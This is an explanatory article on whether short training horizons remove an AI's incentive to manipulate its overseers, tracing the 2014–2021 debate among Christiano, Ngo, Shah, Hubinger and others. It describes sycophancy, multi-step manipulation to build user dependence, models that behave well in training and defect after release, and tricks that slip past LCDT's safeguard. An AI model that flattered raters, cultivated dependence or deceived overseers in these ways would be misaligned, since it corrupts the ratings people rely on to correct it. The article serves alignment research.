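# Whether short time horizons remove AI incentives to manipulate overseers

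## What a time horizon is and what counts as manipulating an overseer

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behavior and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. For chatbots, people usually rate the answers, or a second model predicts how people would rate them. The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgment sets the score. A well-known weakness of this method is that work can earn a better score by merely looking better, and over a longer period an overseer's trust can raise scores too.

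Since 2014, some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have proposed removing part of the incentive to manipulate overseers by shortening the period that reward covers. They argue that if training rewards only the next response or the current conversation, a system gains nothing from influencing what its overseer will do next month. Testing this argument requires some care with the terms "time horizon" and "manipulation", because people have used each to mean several different things.

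### How ratings become behavior

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce states, actions, rewards and policies. The state is the room's temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. At first the policy switches the heater on and off almost at random. Training then raises the probability of choices that led to reward, so the policy learns to heat the room when it is cold without anyone writing that rule down.

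The phrase "led to reward" doesn't specify how long after an action the reward can come. Suppose training credits each action only with the reward at that same moment. A heater takes a while to warm a room, so switching it on in a cold room earns nothing, just like leaving it off, and the thermostat never learns to heat. For it to learn, training must also credit the action with the reward for later warmth.

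Two standard notions settle how much later. An episode, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a run of interaction that stops at some end state, after which a new run starts afresh. A conversation with a chatbot is one of his examples, and its length depends on what both sides happen to do. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards according to how late they come. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best on this sum:

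maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … up to the end of the episode

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now, so r₀ is the reward for the present step, and the general term is γ^t r_t. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Murphy also explains γ more intuitively, as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

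Now set γ to 0. Every term except the first disappears:

maximize the expected value of r₀

Murphy calls such an agent "myopic". It still acts at every step, and training still uses every step, but each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper built around this kind of myopia, that γ = 0 is equivalent to a horizon of one step. The time horizon is therefore how far ahead an action's consequences can be and still affect the reward used to train that action.

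Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this machinery to language models. Engineers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts a score for how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before this step.

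Textbook RLHF already has an unusually short horizon. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Prompts come from a fixed collection, so the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same set-up and describes it as common in the field. Implementations of RLHF typically set γ to 1, but this doesn't extend the horizon to the next answer, because that γ applies only across the words within a single answer, where it lets the first word share in the score of the last.

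Much of the RLHF literature studies something close to rewarding a chatbot for its next response alone, so there is evidence of what such training does. The match is imperfect. Lambert notes that developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer episode, and that the makers of the most complex models no longer publish full details of their training.

### Per response or per episode

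Proposals for short horizons come in two strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In a conversation with ten replies, per-response reward gives the second reply credit only for its own score. Per-episode reward adds up all ten scores, so the second reply also gets credit for anything it did to raise the ninth. An early remark that makes the user more willing to accept a weak answer later therefore earns credit for that effect only under per-episode reward. Neither scheme gives the second reply credit for its effect on next week's conversation. The two time horizons are the same only when the episode is a single response, as in textbook RLHF.

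Neither limit is defined in hours or days. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A forty-page report written in one go is therefore one step, while a system that runs code, reads the output and carries on has begun a second step within seconds. An episode can be a chess game, a chat, or a software project that takes months, and a per-episode limit on the project leaves the system months to manipulate a supervisor. Training may also reward consequences outside the unit that engineers call an episode, so Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training does reward consequences.

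### Four features of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition of manipulation and did not try to impose one. They described the possible definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would increase its reward in training. The formal test is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path that runs from the system's action, through something about the person, such as a belief or a mood, to the reward. For example, a confident tone makes a rater believe that an answer is correct, and that belief raises the score. The time horizon determines which of these paths exist. The path from today's reply, through the user's growing trust, to next week's score exists only if training credits today's reply with next week's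 score. Shortening the horizon does not remove the path through the rater's present belief.

Incentives also depend on ability. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system has little to gain from trying to influence people if it has little power to affect them, but will often have a reason to try if it can do so easily.

They use "intent" to mean that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behavior serves some objective, and they explicitly make no claim about minds or moral status. An incentive can exist without intent, because an incentive depends on the training set-up, while intent depends on how the resulting system works. A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on some other decent strategy first. It may also act on the incentive without any plan. If confident answers score higher than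 hesitant ones, each update makes confidence a little more likely, and after enough updates the model sounds sure of itself when it is wrong. The model can learn this without representing a rater or planning to fool one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on formal definitions of intention, makes the same distinction between an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, which concern intention, and whether the best policies would benefit from control over the thing in question, which concerns incentives.

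A model can also produce manipulative output that no rating ever favored. Internet text contains plenty of manipulation, and a model trained to imitate that text may reproduce the manipulation. Even an untrained system could, with tiny probability, produce manipulative output by chance.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its covertness, which is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behavior. If the person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully agree to it and coercion when they don't. Manipulation doesn't have to involve falsehood, as in their example of a speaker who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Carroll and colleagues treat deception, which works by creating false beliefs, as one special kind of manipulation.

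Harm is the most contested of the four. Changing the default on organ-donor forms changes what people choose without their thinking about it, and many would call the result good. A program that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless without one. Calling an influence harmful requires saying what the person would have been like without it and why that would have been better, and people can dispute both. When the person is an overseer, though, one harm is fairly easy to state, which is that the ratings stop tracking the quality of the work and any system trained on them learns the error.

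Later definitions keep most of these elements but weight them differently. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behavior in multi-turn conversations, builds on Carroll and colleagues and defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that gets around rational deliberation in the service of "the manipulator's predefined goals". This definition includes intent, which suits a study of scheming chatbots but would exclude the model that came to express false confidence because confidence scored well. An analysis of time horizons should include that case, since a training incentive can produce the behavior with or without a plan.

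*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. On this definition, manipulation always does some harm, even if the person's beliefs and behavior don't change, and any bad outcome is a separate matter. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, people talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health while the model pursued a hidden goal. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds or behavior, so evaluators shouldn't infer that manipulation succeeded from the number of cues, or that none occurred from a failure to persuade. The hidden goal came from an instruction in the prompt and not from reward, so the result is little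 evidence about what training encourages.

### Four routes to influence over an overseer

The claim that short horizons remove the incentive to manipulate overseers divides into four separate claims, because an AI can come to influence an overseer in four ways.

**Manipulation for the current rating.** The system flatters, overstates its confidence or hides a flaw, and the response under review scores higher. A familiar example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues class it as single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action receives a high reward. Even the shortest time horizon includes that reward. In RLHF, the score may come from a reward model rather than a person. The language model then learns a style that the reward model predicts people will like, even where the people whose comparisons trained it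 were mistaken.

**Investment in later influence.** The system accepts a lower rating now to gain trust, dependence or changed preferences that raise its later ratings. Carroll and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which pick the next video or post. A recommender cannot addict anyone with one recommendation, but one that optimizes over many can shift a user gradually. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps together. Short-horizon proposals are meant to prevent this, and their logic looks sound as far as it goes, because if training never connects the later gain to the earlier sacrifice, it treats the sacrifice only as a low score.

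**Lasting influence as a by-product.** An overseer can remove the reward for long-term influence without removing the influence itself. For example, a flattering reply that scores well today may also leave the user a bit more attached to the chatbot and less inclined to check it tomorrow, even though training gave no credit for the attachment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may be behind the spread of angry posts and clickbait on social media. A recommender that only counts the next click is rewarded for promoting such material, whatever it does to people's moods and beliefs over a year. They consider this explanation plausible but unproven, since network effects could produce the same pattern.

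A model might learn long-term aims even if training never rewarded them. Carlsmith's example in *Scheming AIs* is a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, because both aims can earn the same score in training. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects such arguments, lists six routes to this result. One is that an aim without a deadline is simpler than one with a deadline. Another is that a model that imitates people may take on their long-term aims. A model with such aims could give up reward during training for the sake of something afterwards. From outside, this resembles investment in later influence, but it has a different source and needs a different remedy, because the horizon determines what training rewards, not what a model ends up pursuing. Carlsmith grants that when he wrote,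 the case for worrying about such models rested chiefly on theoretical argument.

### An invented example with three advisers

The numbers in this example are made up. A user consults an AI adviser in three sessions and rates each from 0 to 1. Training can produce one of three policies. The honest adviser gives sound advice, some of it unwelcome. The flatterer tells the user what they hope to hear. The dependence-builder spends the first session discouraging the user from consulting anyone else, which the user finds a little unpleasant, and then gets high ratings from a user who has no other source of advice.

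| Policy | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Flatterer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Dependence-builder | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.5 |

With a horizon of one session, training compares only the first-session ratings, so the flatterer wins with 0.8 and the dependence-builder comes last. With a horizon of three sessions and no discounting, the dependence-builder wins with 2.5, against 2.4 and 2.1 for the other two, so honesty doesn't win under either horizon.

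The flatterer is still ahead after two sessions, 1.6 to 1.55, and the dependence-builder passes it only in the third. If training discounts each later session by a further factor of γ, the dependence-builder comes out ahead over the three sessions only when 0.15(γ + γ²) exceeds 0.2, its deficit from the first session. That requires a γ above about 0.76, so a designer worried only about the dependence-builder doesn't have to reduce γ all the way to 0.

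No value of γ makes the honest adviser win, because the flatterer outscores it in every session, so the ratings themselves would have to change. If the user learned to spot flattery and marked it down to 0.65, the honest adviser would win under the one-session horizon, with 0.7 against 0.65 for the flatterer and 0.6 for the dependence-builder. Under the three-session horizon, the dependence-builder would still win with 2.5. On these numbers, a short horizon does not make honesty score highest on its own, and about the most it does is limit what the overseer has to judge correctly to the current session.

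One-session training gives only partial protection even against dependence. It no longer reinforces creating dependence on purpose, which scores only 0.6 in the session where it happens. But if a user is already dependent when the second session starts, replies that exploit the dependence score 0.95 in that session, more than flattery's 0.8, so training still reinforces them. If flattery also creates some dependence by accident, one-session training can produce both the dependent users and the replies that exploit them.

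## The case for short-horizon approval and the dispute over manipulation, 2014 to 2021

If an AI system is trained only on the immediate score for each action, it can learn about the action's later consequences only through that score. Someone must therefore predict those consequences before giving the score. The researchers who first proposed this kind of training gave that job to the overseer, and some of them expected that an agent that left long-range prediction to its overseer would have little reason to manipulate the overseer. Others doubted this, and the two sides debated it between 2014 and 2021 in essays and comment threads, mostly without experiments.

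### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, described the idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014). In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to best achieve its goal.

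In chess, the drawback is that Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, so he passes up a winning sacrifice if Hugh would mistake it for a blunder. Christiano concluded that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by his own ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower.

This is a bad trade-off if Hugh is an ordinary person with ten seconds to spare, and much of *Approval directed agents* is about making him more capable. Arthur usually predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it, so the imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants, and hours to consider a decision that Arthur makes in a moment. Hugh can also rate small internal steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and Christiano thought a system built from many such steps could be much smarter than Hugh. Finally, an approval-directed agent can advise Hugh on overseeing its successor.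 Christiano wanted to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together, so that the overseer always understood enough to catch the agent's mistakes.

Hugh is supposed to look ahead when he rates. If he expects one action to have better consequences than another, he should rate it higher. The scheme therefore combines a far-sighted rating with a short-sighted use of it, and the details of the rating matter. Christiano's example is a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, when Arthur also thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives across. Suppose Hugh instead gives 0.995 for waiting, whatever the state of the bridge. Then Arthur waits. (The 0.995 is invented, but Christiano's advice was to penalize a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution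 only a little.)

### What Christiano expected of manipulation

In one version of the proposal, Arthur learns from examples. Hugh sometimes rates an action, Arthur updates his model of Hugh's ratings, and at each step Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval. *Approval directed agents* compares this design with AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that maximizes its total future reward. If Hugh typed in AIXI's rewards, AIXI would have a reason to manipulate him, since making him more generous would increase its later rewards. Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments." Arthur compares only the ratings he predicts for the actions available now, so the prospect of higher ratings later doesn't affect his choice.

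Christiano acknowledged that Arthur predicts what Hugh will say in the future, which depends partly on what Arthur does now. Christiano thought the design might turn out fine with caution, but he would not have used it where the stakes were high.

The claim also doesn't cover actions that are themselves rated wrongly. *Approval directed agents* acknowledges that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take them. The first detailed proposal for short-horizon approval thus already accepted that an agent could benefit from manipulating its current rating. Christiano proposed making Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for actions that fool him, so Arthur would not run it. One reader objected that this moves Hugh's errors down a level without removing them,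 and the proposal does depend on Hugh judging the steps of Arthur's reasoning more reliably than their result.

Christiano also argued that the scheme's failures are easier to correct than those of a goal-directed agent. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, and people notice and fix the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the error from them. But *Approval directed agents* allows for one exception, which is that Hugh might approve of the actions that conceal the mistake. An overseer who has already been deceived could easily do that.

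In a follow-up, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a training procedure. One learner, A, proposes an action, and about 99% of the time the system carries it out. The rest of the time, a second learner, B, may challenge the proposal. If B does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from as many AI assistants as she needs. Training rewards each output only for its own score.

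*Concrete approval-directed agents*, the follow-up, expresses more concern about manipulation than the original. It warns that as AI systems become more sophisticated, they may find unintended ways to make the user express approval. Christiano divided these into recoverable attacks, such as a deception that B could rebut, and unrecoverable ones, such as threatening the operator or breaking into her computer to register approval before B can respond. The main protection is that the operator will have practiced on slightly weaker systems and can consult other systems as strong as A. Christiano said it was unclear how well this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users. He had already dropped one safeguard, a less intelligent filter that read the learners' output before the operator did, because the learners might implicitly communicate with the filter too.

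None of these protections comes from the short horizon. They all work by helping the operator to judge the action in front of her.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against the whole approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). He considered myopic agents whose reward is an approval function M(s,a), the overseer's rating of action a in situation s.

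Much of Ngo's case concerned the usefulness of agents trained on approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer only has to recognize a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, learned from who won. Ngo argued that training it on approval would have required its makers to understand the merits of each move before the program did, which might have delayed it by years or decades. The same difficulty arises when an overseer must rate a speech from the draft, without seeing how the audience reacts. Ngo granted that feedback on plans spanning decades has to involve prediction anyway, because nobody can wait that long to give a reward. He also granted that his argument applied less to agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories.

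He next claimed that taking on this burden provides no inherent safety. Suppose an ordinary agent, trained on some reward, does well by planning how to reach high-reward situations. Suppose a myopic agent is instead trained on approval that correctly measures how much future reward each action leads to. It also does well by working out which actions lead to those situations, so it may learn the same planning and show the same dangerous behavior.

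### Converting approval into reward

Ngo supported this with a piece of algebra that runs in the other direction, from approval to reward. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action for an agent that will act optimally from then on. Write Q*(s,a) for that value, R for the reward, s′ for the next situation and a′ for the actions available there. Then

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′)

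with the maximum taken over a′, and with an average over s′ if chance plays a part. In words, the value of an action is its reward now plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Ngo put the approval function M where Q* stands and solved for the reward:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

For an ordinary, far-sighted agent given this reward, M satisfies the Bellman equation, because the equation adds back exactly the term that R subtracts. If γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so M(s,a) is the true long-run value of each action for this agent. The best action in any situation is therefore the one with the highest M, which is also the action a myopic agent trained on M would take. So any approval function has a matching reward that gives a far-sighted agent the same optimal policy as the myopic one.

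This is easy to read too much into, because the matching reward is peculiar, as the invented advisers from the previous section show. In this example, γ is 0.9, and the best rating available in the next session is 0.8 with an independent user and 0.95 with a dependent one. The third session is the last, so nothing is subtracted there.

| Reward given to a far-sighted agent | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Discounted total |
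|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer, plain ratings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.17 |
| Dependence-builder, plain ratings | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.22 |
| Flatterer, converted reward | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Dependence-builder, converted reward | −0.255 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Building dependence gives the agent a higher total when the reward is the plain ratings, but a lower one under the converted reward, which reduces each total to the first session's rating. The conversion subtracts in advance any later rise in ratings that the agent can expect, so the agent gains nothing by making the user more compliant. The algebra is right, but the far-sighted agent matches a myopic one here only because its reward cancels the benefit of later influence. A far-sighted agent given the raw ratings would behave differently. Computing the converted reward would also require knowing how generously a dependent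 user was about to rate.

In a comment under Ngo's post, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, asked why anyone would do the conversion, since approval already identifies which actions deserve credit and the converted reward makes the agent work that out again. Ngo's post had already said that myopic training would do better after this conversion alone. Another commenter argued that the equivalence proves too much, because one can also invent a reward that makes a randomly chosen policy optimal, and nobody would infer from this that random policies seek power.

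Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the training set-up. If an agent can raise its own feedback at certain times, the two kinds of training may diverge sharply, because the far-sighted agent learns to seek out those times while the myopic agent learns at most to exploit them when they occur. He didn't think this mattered much for tampering with code, which an agent is unlikely to discover by accident. Manipulating people seemed different to him because there are presumably many ways to do it, and an agent that manipulated people slightly would get slightly more reward and learn to do it more. He found this argument for myopia "somewhat persuasive" and needed a separate reply to it.

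### A novel, one paragraph at a time

He replied with a thought experiment in which a myopic agent is learning to write bestselling novels. It may submit only one paragraph at a time, so that it has no incentive to manipulate anyone over the length of a book. The agent plans a sequence of paragraphs that would make a good novel and contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge how well the first paragraph works as an opening, the supervisor has to predict the rest, so she imagines the propaganda too. It sways her slightly, she rates the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate her.

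The supervisor could predict that there will be propaganda without imagining it in detail, but Ngo replied that she would then be unable to tell whether it helps the book sell. If her predictions are too coarse to reproduce the manipulation, they are probably also too coarse for her to reward other plans that depend on detail. He compared this with building a rocket in simulation, where the supervisor must approve of particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them. Ngo thought it unlikely that her predictions would be detailed enough for rockets but too coarse for propaganda, because engineering generally tolerates less error than persuasion does.

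According to this argument, myopic agents can compete with ordinary ones only if their supervisors evaluate long-term consequences so thoroughly that manipulation returns. Someone content with weaker agents can accept the argument and still use short horizons.

Ngo's argument also assumes that the supervisor predicts what this particular agent will write. She could instead rate the opening paragraph by how well a trusted author could continue from it, and then she would never be exposed to the agent's own propaganda. That rating would predict the finished book less accurately, and Ngo could reply that a competitive agent needs accuracy. Still, the supervisor has this option, so his dilemma is weaker than it looks.

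Even where the argument works, training never rewards the first paragraph for a later rating. Ngo's case is therefore manipulation aimed at the current rating. It is unusual because the manipulative text doesn't exist yet.

### Waiting to see what happens

To get around the loss of foresight, Shah suggested letting the agent finish a whole sequence of actions and showing the overseer everything that followed. The overseer would then approve or disapprove of each action separately. The agent still gets no credit from later rewards, so the algorithm remains myopic. Ngo called this semi-myopia.

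The three approaches differ in how they reward an agent for emailing someone a question. Under strict myopia, the overseer has to rate the email when the agent sends it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give it 0 at first and reward the agent later, when a helpful answer arrives. Under semi-myopia, she doesn't have to predict whether the email will be useful, because she waits for the answer before rating the act of sending it.

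Semi-myopia also restores the incentive for multi-step manipulation. In Ngo's version, a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final situation is wonderful. If she reviews the whole series at that point, she approves of every action in it, and training reinforces them all. An ordinary agent would learn the same behavior by getting a high reward at the end and assigning credit to its earlier actions, whereas under semi-myopia the supervisor assigns that credit. In the adviser example, a user who rated all three sessions only after the third, when already dependent, might well rate the unpleasant first session highly, and training would then reward building dependence even with γ = 0.

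Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over some number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before evaluating. Ngo admitted that he had confused rating an action by its observed consequences with reinforcing it through later rewards, and he edited the post to separate the two. He thought semi-myopia recovered some competitiveness but was more vulnerable to manipulation, and that the size of the trade-off was unsettled. Another of his objections still stood after the exchange, which was that cutting the run off early doesn't stop manipulation if the supervisor imagines the remaining steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-dependent approval experimentally in 2025.

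The time horizon therefore depends on the value of γ, on when the overseer gives her rating, and on what has happened to her by then.

### Small errors in approval and small errors in reward

Shah conceded that an overseer who must judge plans in advance has a harder job, and that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward. He also accepted that myopic training may not produce an agent that thinks myopically, which is a separate question about what models learn. But he argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe optimal, whereas a small error in approval probably won't.

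His reason was that most simple rewards favor the same intermediate aims. An agent that gets points for berries, or for nearly anything else, does better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Approval doesn't have this tendency, since the agent gains from seizing resources only if the overseer approves of that. Shah's real example was a boat in a racing game that learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling.

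Ngo answered with the example of an overseer who approves of actions insofar as she expects them to lead to more berries. He argued that if she predicts well, she will also approve of gathering resources, and the agent will learn the same intermediate aims. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries. Ngo said she could also withhold reward at that point. Shah thought people were better at giving approval than reward, but Ngo doubted that this would hold for agents good enough to invent their own strategies, when nobody knows in advance what an action is worth.

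By the end they agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought that people usually follow habits and rules of thumb. He also expected schemes such as debate, in which one AI system criticizes another in front of a human judge, to make the overseer more capable than the agent. If the agent were more capable than its overseer, he did not expect myopic training to do much better than ordinary training.

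Shah treated manipulation as one case of his general point. His argument gives reason to think that fooling an overseer who rates single actions is less likely to be part of a large plan, but he did not claim that she is hard to fool. The argument offers little reassurance about a confident wrong answer that she approves because she believes it.

### Training on the overseer's own answers

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offered a different kind of counterexample, in which the overseer writes her own answer instead of rating the model's output, and a formula scores the model by how close it came to hers. The scheme was imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of the model, then repeats the process with the improved model. Its idealized limit is called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers questions with the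 help of other people who have the same kind of help, and so on.

Under such training, a manipulative output does not score higher for influencing anyone. If the overseer would have written a plain answer, a flattering one scores worse because it is further from that answer. This removes the causal path from the output through the overseer's beliefs to the score, including the part within a single interaction, which no choice of γ could remove.

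Ngo added a note to his post calling this a reasonable point, but it didn't change his overall view because he did not expect imitative amplification to keep up with other methods. He also asked why training would favor a model that tries to match the overseer over one that has adopted the overseer's goals, since the two might behave alike in training. Hubinger was mainly interested in how a model thinks, and he considered it quite plausible that training without a short horizon could produce the kind of myopic thinking he wanted.

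Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, pointed out a limit to the counterexample. He agreed with Shah that an approval-directed berry collector gains no approval from steps that help it fool its judge later, while a far-sighted approval seeker might value them highly. But a model trained entirely myopically to imitate the far-sighted seeker would take those steps too. Imitation protects against manipulation only to the extent that the person or system being imitated doesn't manipulate. Demski added that for HCH it matters whether errors stay separate or spread, because one wrong conclusion about human values could affect many of the answers that depend on it.

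Removing the rating also has a drawback. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, and a model trained on approval can benefit from this while a pure imitator can't. Christiano had raised this problem in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where he described mimicry as a possible answer to manipulation but one with "obvious difficulties" in tasks where machines surpass people or can succeed only in an inhuman way.

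### Manipulation without a bid for power

Alex Turner, who studied when optimal policies seek power, questioned how bad the remaining manipulation would be. He compared rewarding an agent when he has a fun day with rewarding it for actions he approves of because he expects them to lead to a fun day. An agent that maximizes the first reward might take over the world. The second would go equally wrong only if many separate approvals added up to a dangerous policy, and Turner was not convinced that they would.

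Ngo said the judgments aren't separate, because Turner would be rating every action by whether it leads to a fun day. He repeated the case of a supervisor misled by a series of actions. Turner replied that this showed manipulation, not power-seeking. He said that seeking power over people involves manipulating them, but an agent can manipulate someone without seeking power. Another commenter suggested that a realistic approval-seeker would manipulate only Turner and his immediate surroundings, although an unlimited search for the action with the highest possible approval might find something that looked like taking over the world.

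Ngo then argued directly that myopic agents would seek power. To be competitive, a myopic agent needs a supervisor who approves of actions that help to reach valuable situations, and gaining power usually helps. The supervisor might refuse to approve of gaining unauthorized power, but a reward function could penalize this too if she noticed it. Turner conceded that he had been thinking about how agents reason, while Ngo was writing about how people train them. He identified Ngo's last point as the probable crux but did not return to it in the thread.

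Turner's distinction still holds despite that concession. A chatbot that flatters its user to get a better rating is manipulating an overseer, even though it seeks nothing beyond the rating. Such flattery is evidence against the claim that short horizons remove manipulation, but it doesn't show that the same training leads to the larger catastrophes that Shah and Ngo had in mind.

### A decision rule that ignores effects on other agents

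In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Hubinger and Adam Shimi tried to remove the incentive to manipulate overseers from the agent's own reasoning. They described a rule for choosing actions, whereas Ngo had discussed a way of training. They were not satisfied with limiting how far ahead the agent plans, because too short a limit makes the agent useless, too long a limit permits deception, and nobody knows where to set it.

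Lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, modifies causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. An agent following causal decision theory draws a diagram of what causes what and uses it to trace the consequences of each option. LCDT first changes the diagram by cutting the last link on every path from the agent's choice to someone else's decision. It treats the agent's own later decisions the same way. LCDT replaces each cut link with a fixed guess about what the agent will do, and works out the other party's decision from that guess.

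Suppose a chatbot's user rates flattery 0.8 and honest advice 0.7, and the fixed guess is that the chatbot flatters half the time. An ordinary agent would flatter. Under LCDT, the expected rating is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75 whichever reply the chatbot gives, so flattery has no advantage. Nor would a threat or a convincing lie, because they all work by changing what a person decides. LCDT goes further than any time limit because it removes the incentive within a single exchange as well as across many.

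*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* also tests the rule on cases where manipulation takes several steps. In one, an agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts a human's choice. If it predicts wrongly in every round before the last, the human will copy its final answer, which guarantees it a valuable match. An agent following ordinary causal decision theory deliberately gets the earlier rounds wrong to secure that match. An LCDT agent assumes its earlier answers cannot affect the human's final choice, so it predicts honestly every time.

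Another test imitates a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves after release. The agent cannot tell whether it is in training or has been released. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting after release earns 4, so an ordinary agent has some reason to cooperate and wait. An LCDT agent defects at once because it gives no weight to how an overseer will react, which is what Hubinger and Shimi wanted. Hubinger explained in the comments that LCDT was meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, which is different from one with good aims. If such an agent is going to do something bad, it does so in training, where people can see and correct it.

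### Objections to LCDT

Hubinger and Shimi themselves pointed out the most obvious drawback, which is that an LCDT agent cannot pursue human approval when the approval is a person's decision. In the chatbot example, flattery, honest advice and gibberish all have an expected rating of 0.75. Such an agent would also have no reason to ask someone to open a door. Koen Holtman, who had worked on related designs, commented on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that if a human supplies the reward, any random policy looks as good as any other. He thought the rule might work well where the reward comes from a sensor, because it would then weaken the incentive to manipulate bystanders.

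Hubinger and Shimi saw imitation as the main use. If the agent is scored only on how closely its output matches what HCH would say, no person's reaction to the output affects the score, and the agent can work normally. Their proposal was therefore close to Hubinger's answer to Ngo. Shimi admitted that an agent imitating a deceptive system may be deceptive too, and he was less confident than Hubinger that HCH would not be deceptive.

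Joe Collman objected most strongly to LCDT. In his example, you are flying a kite and an LCDT agent is considering whether to burn it. The agent has to assume that its choice won't affect what you do next, so even if it burns the kite, it expects you to steer it left or right with the same probability as before. This makes its model of the world contradictory. Hubinger was willing to accept this, arguing that the contradiction arises only when the agent chooses and that it can learn from an accurate model the rest of the time. Collman also worried that an agent that ignores its effects on people might do them enormous harm for a trivial gain elsewhere. Hubinger again answered that such behavior would show up in training.

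Collman also found that the cut doesn't block one way of misleading people. Just before a person presses one of two buttons, an agent could rewire them so that each does what the other used to do. This changes the result of the person's decision without changing the decision itself. Shimi replied that the agent would have no motive to hide the rewiring. Collman agreed, but noted that it would have no motive to reveal it either. If people keep correcting the tricks they notice, the remaining tricks may be ones they don't notice.

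LCDT also needs a diagram that labels the agents correctly. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that all its guarantees disappear without this. If the model represents a person as a mass of cells or signals, with no part marked as an agent, LCDT cuts no links and the system is free to deceive that person. One commenter imagined a capable system reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but had found useful inputs to a biological neural network.

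The rule also makes planning difficult because it treats the agent's later choices as beyond its influence and uses a fixed guess about what they will be. If the guess is that the agent will do nothing more, the agent never starts a job that takes two steps. If the guess is that the agent will carry on sensibly, it can start long projects again, such as the paper's example of a paperclip factory, as long as no other agent stands in the way. The paper did not resolve how to choose the guess.

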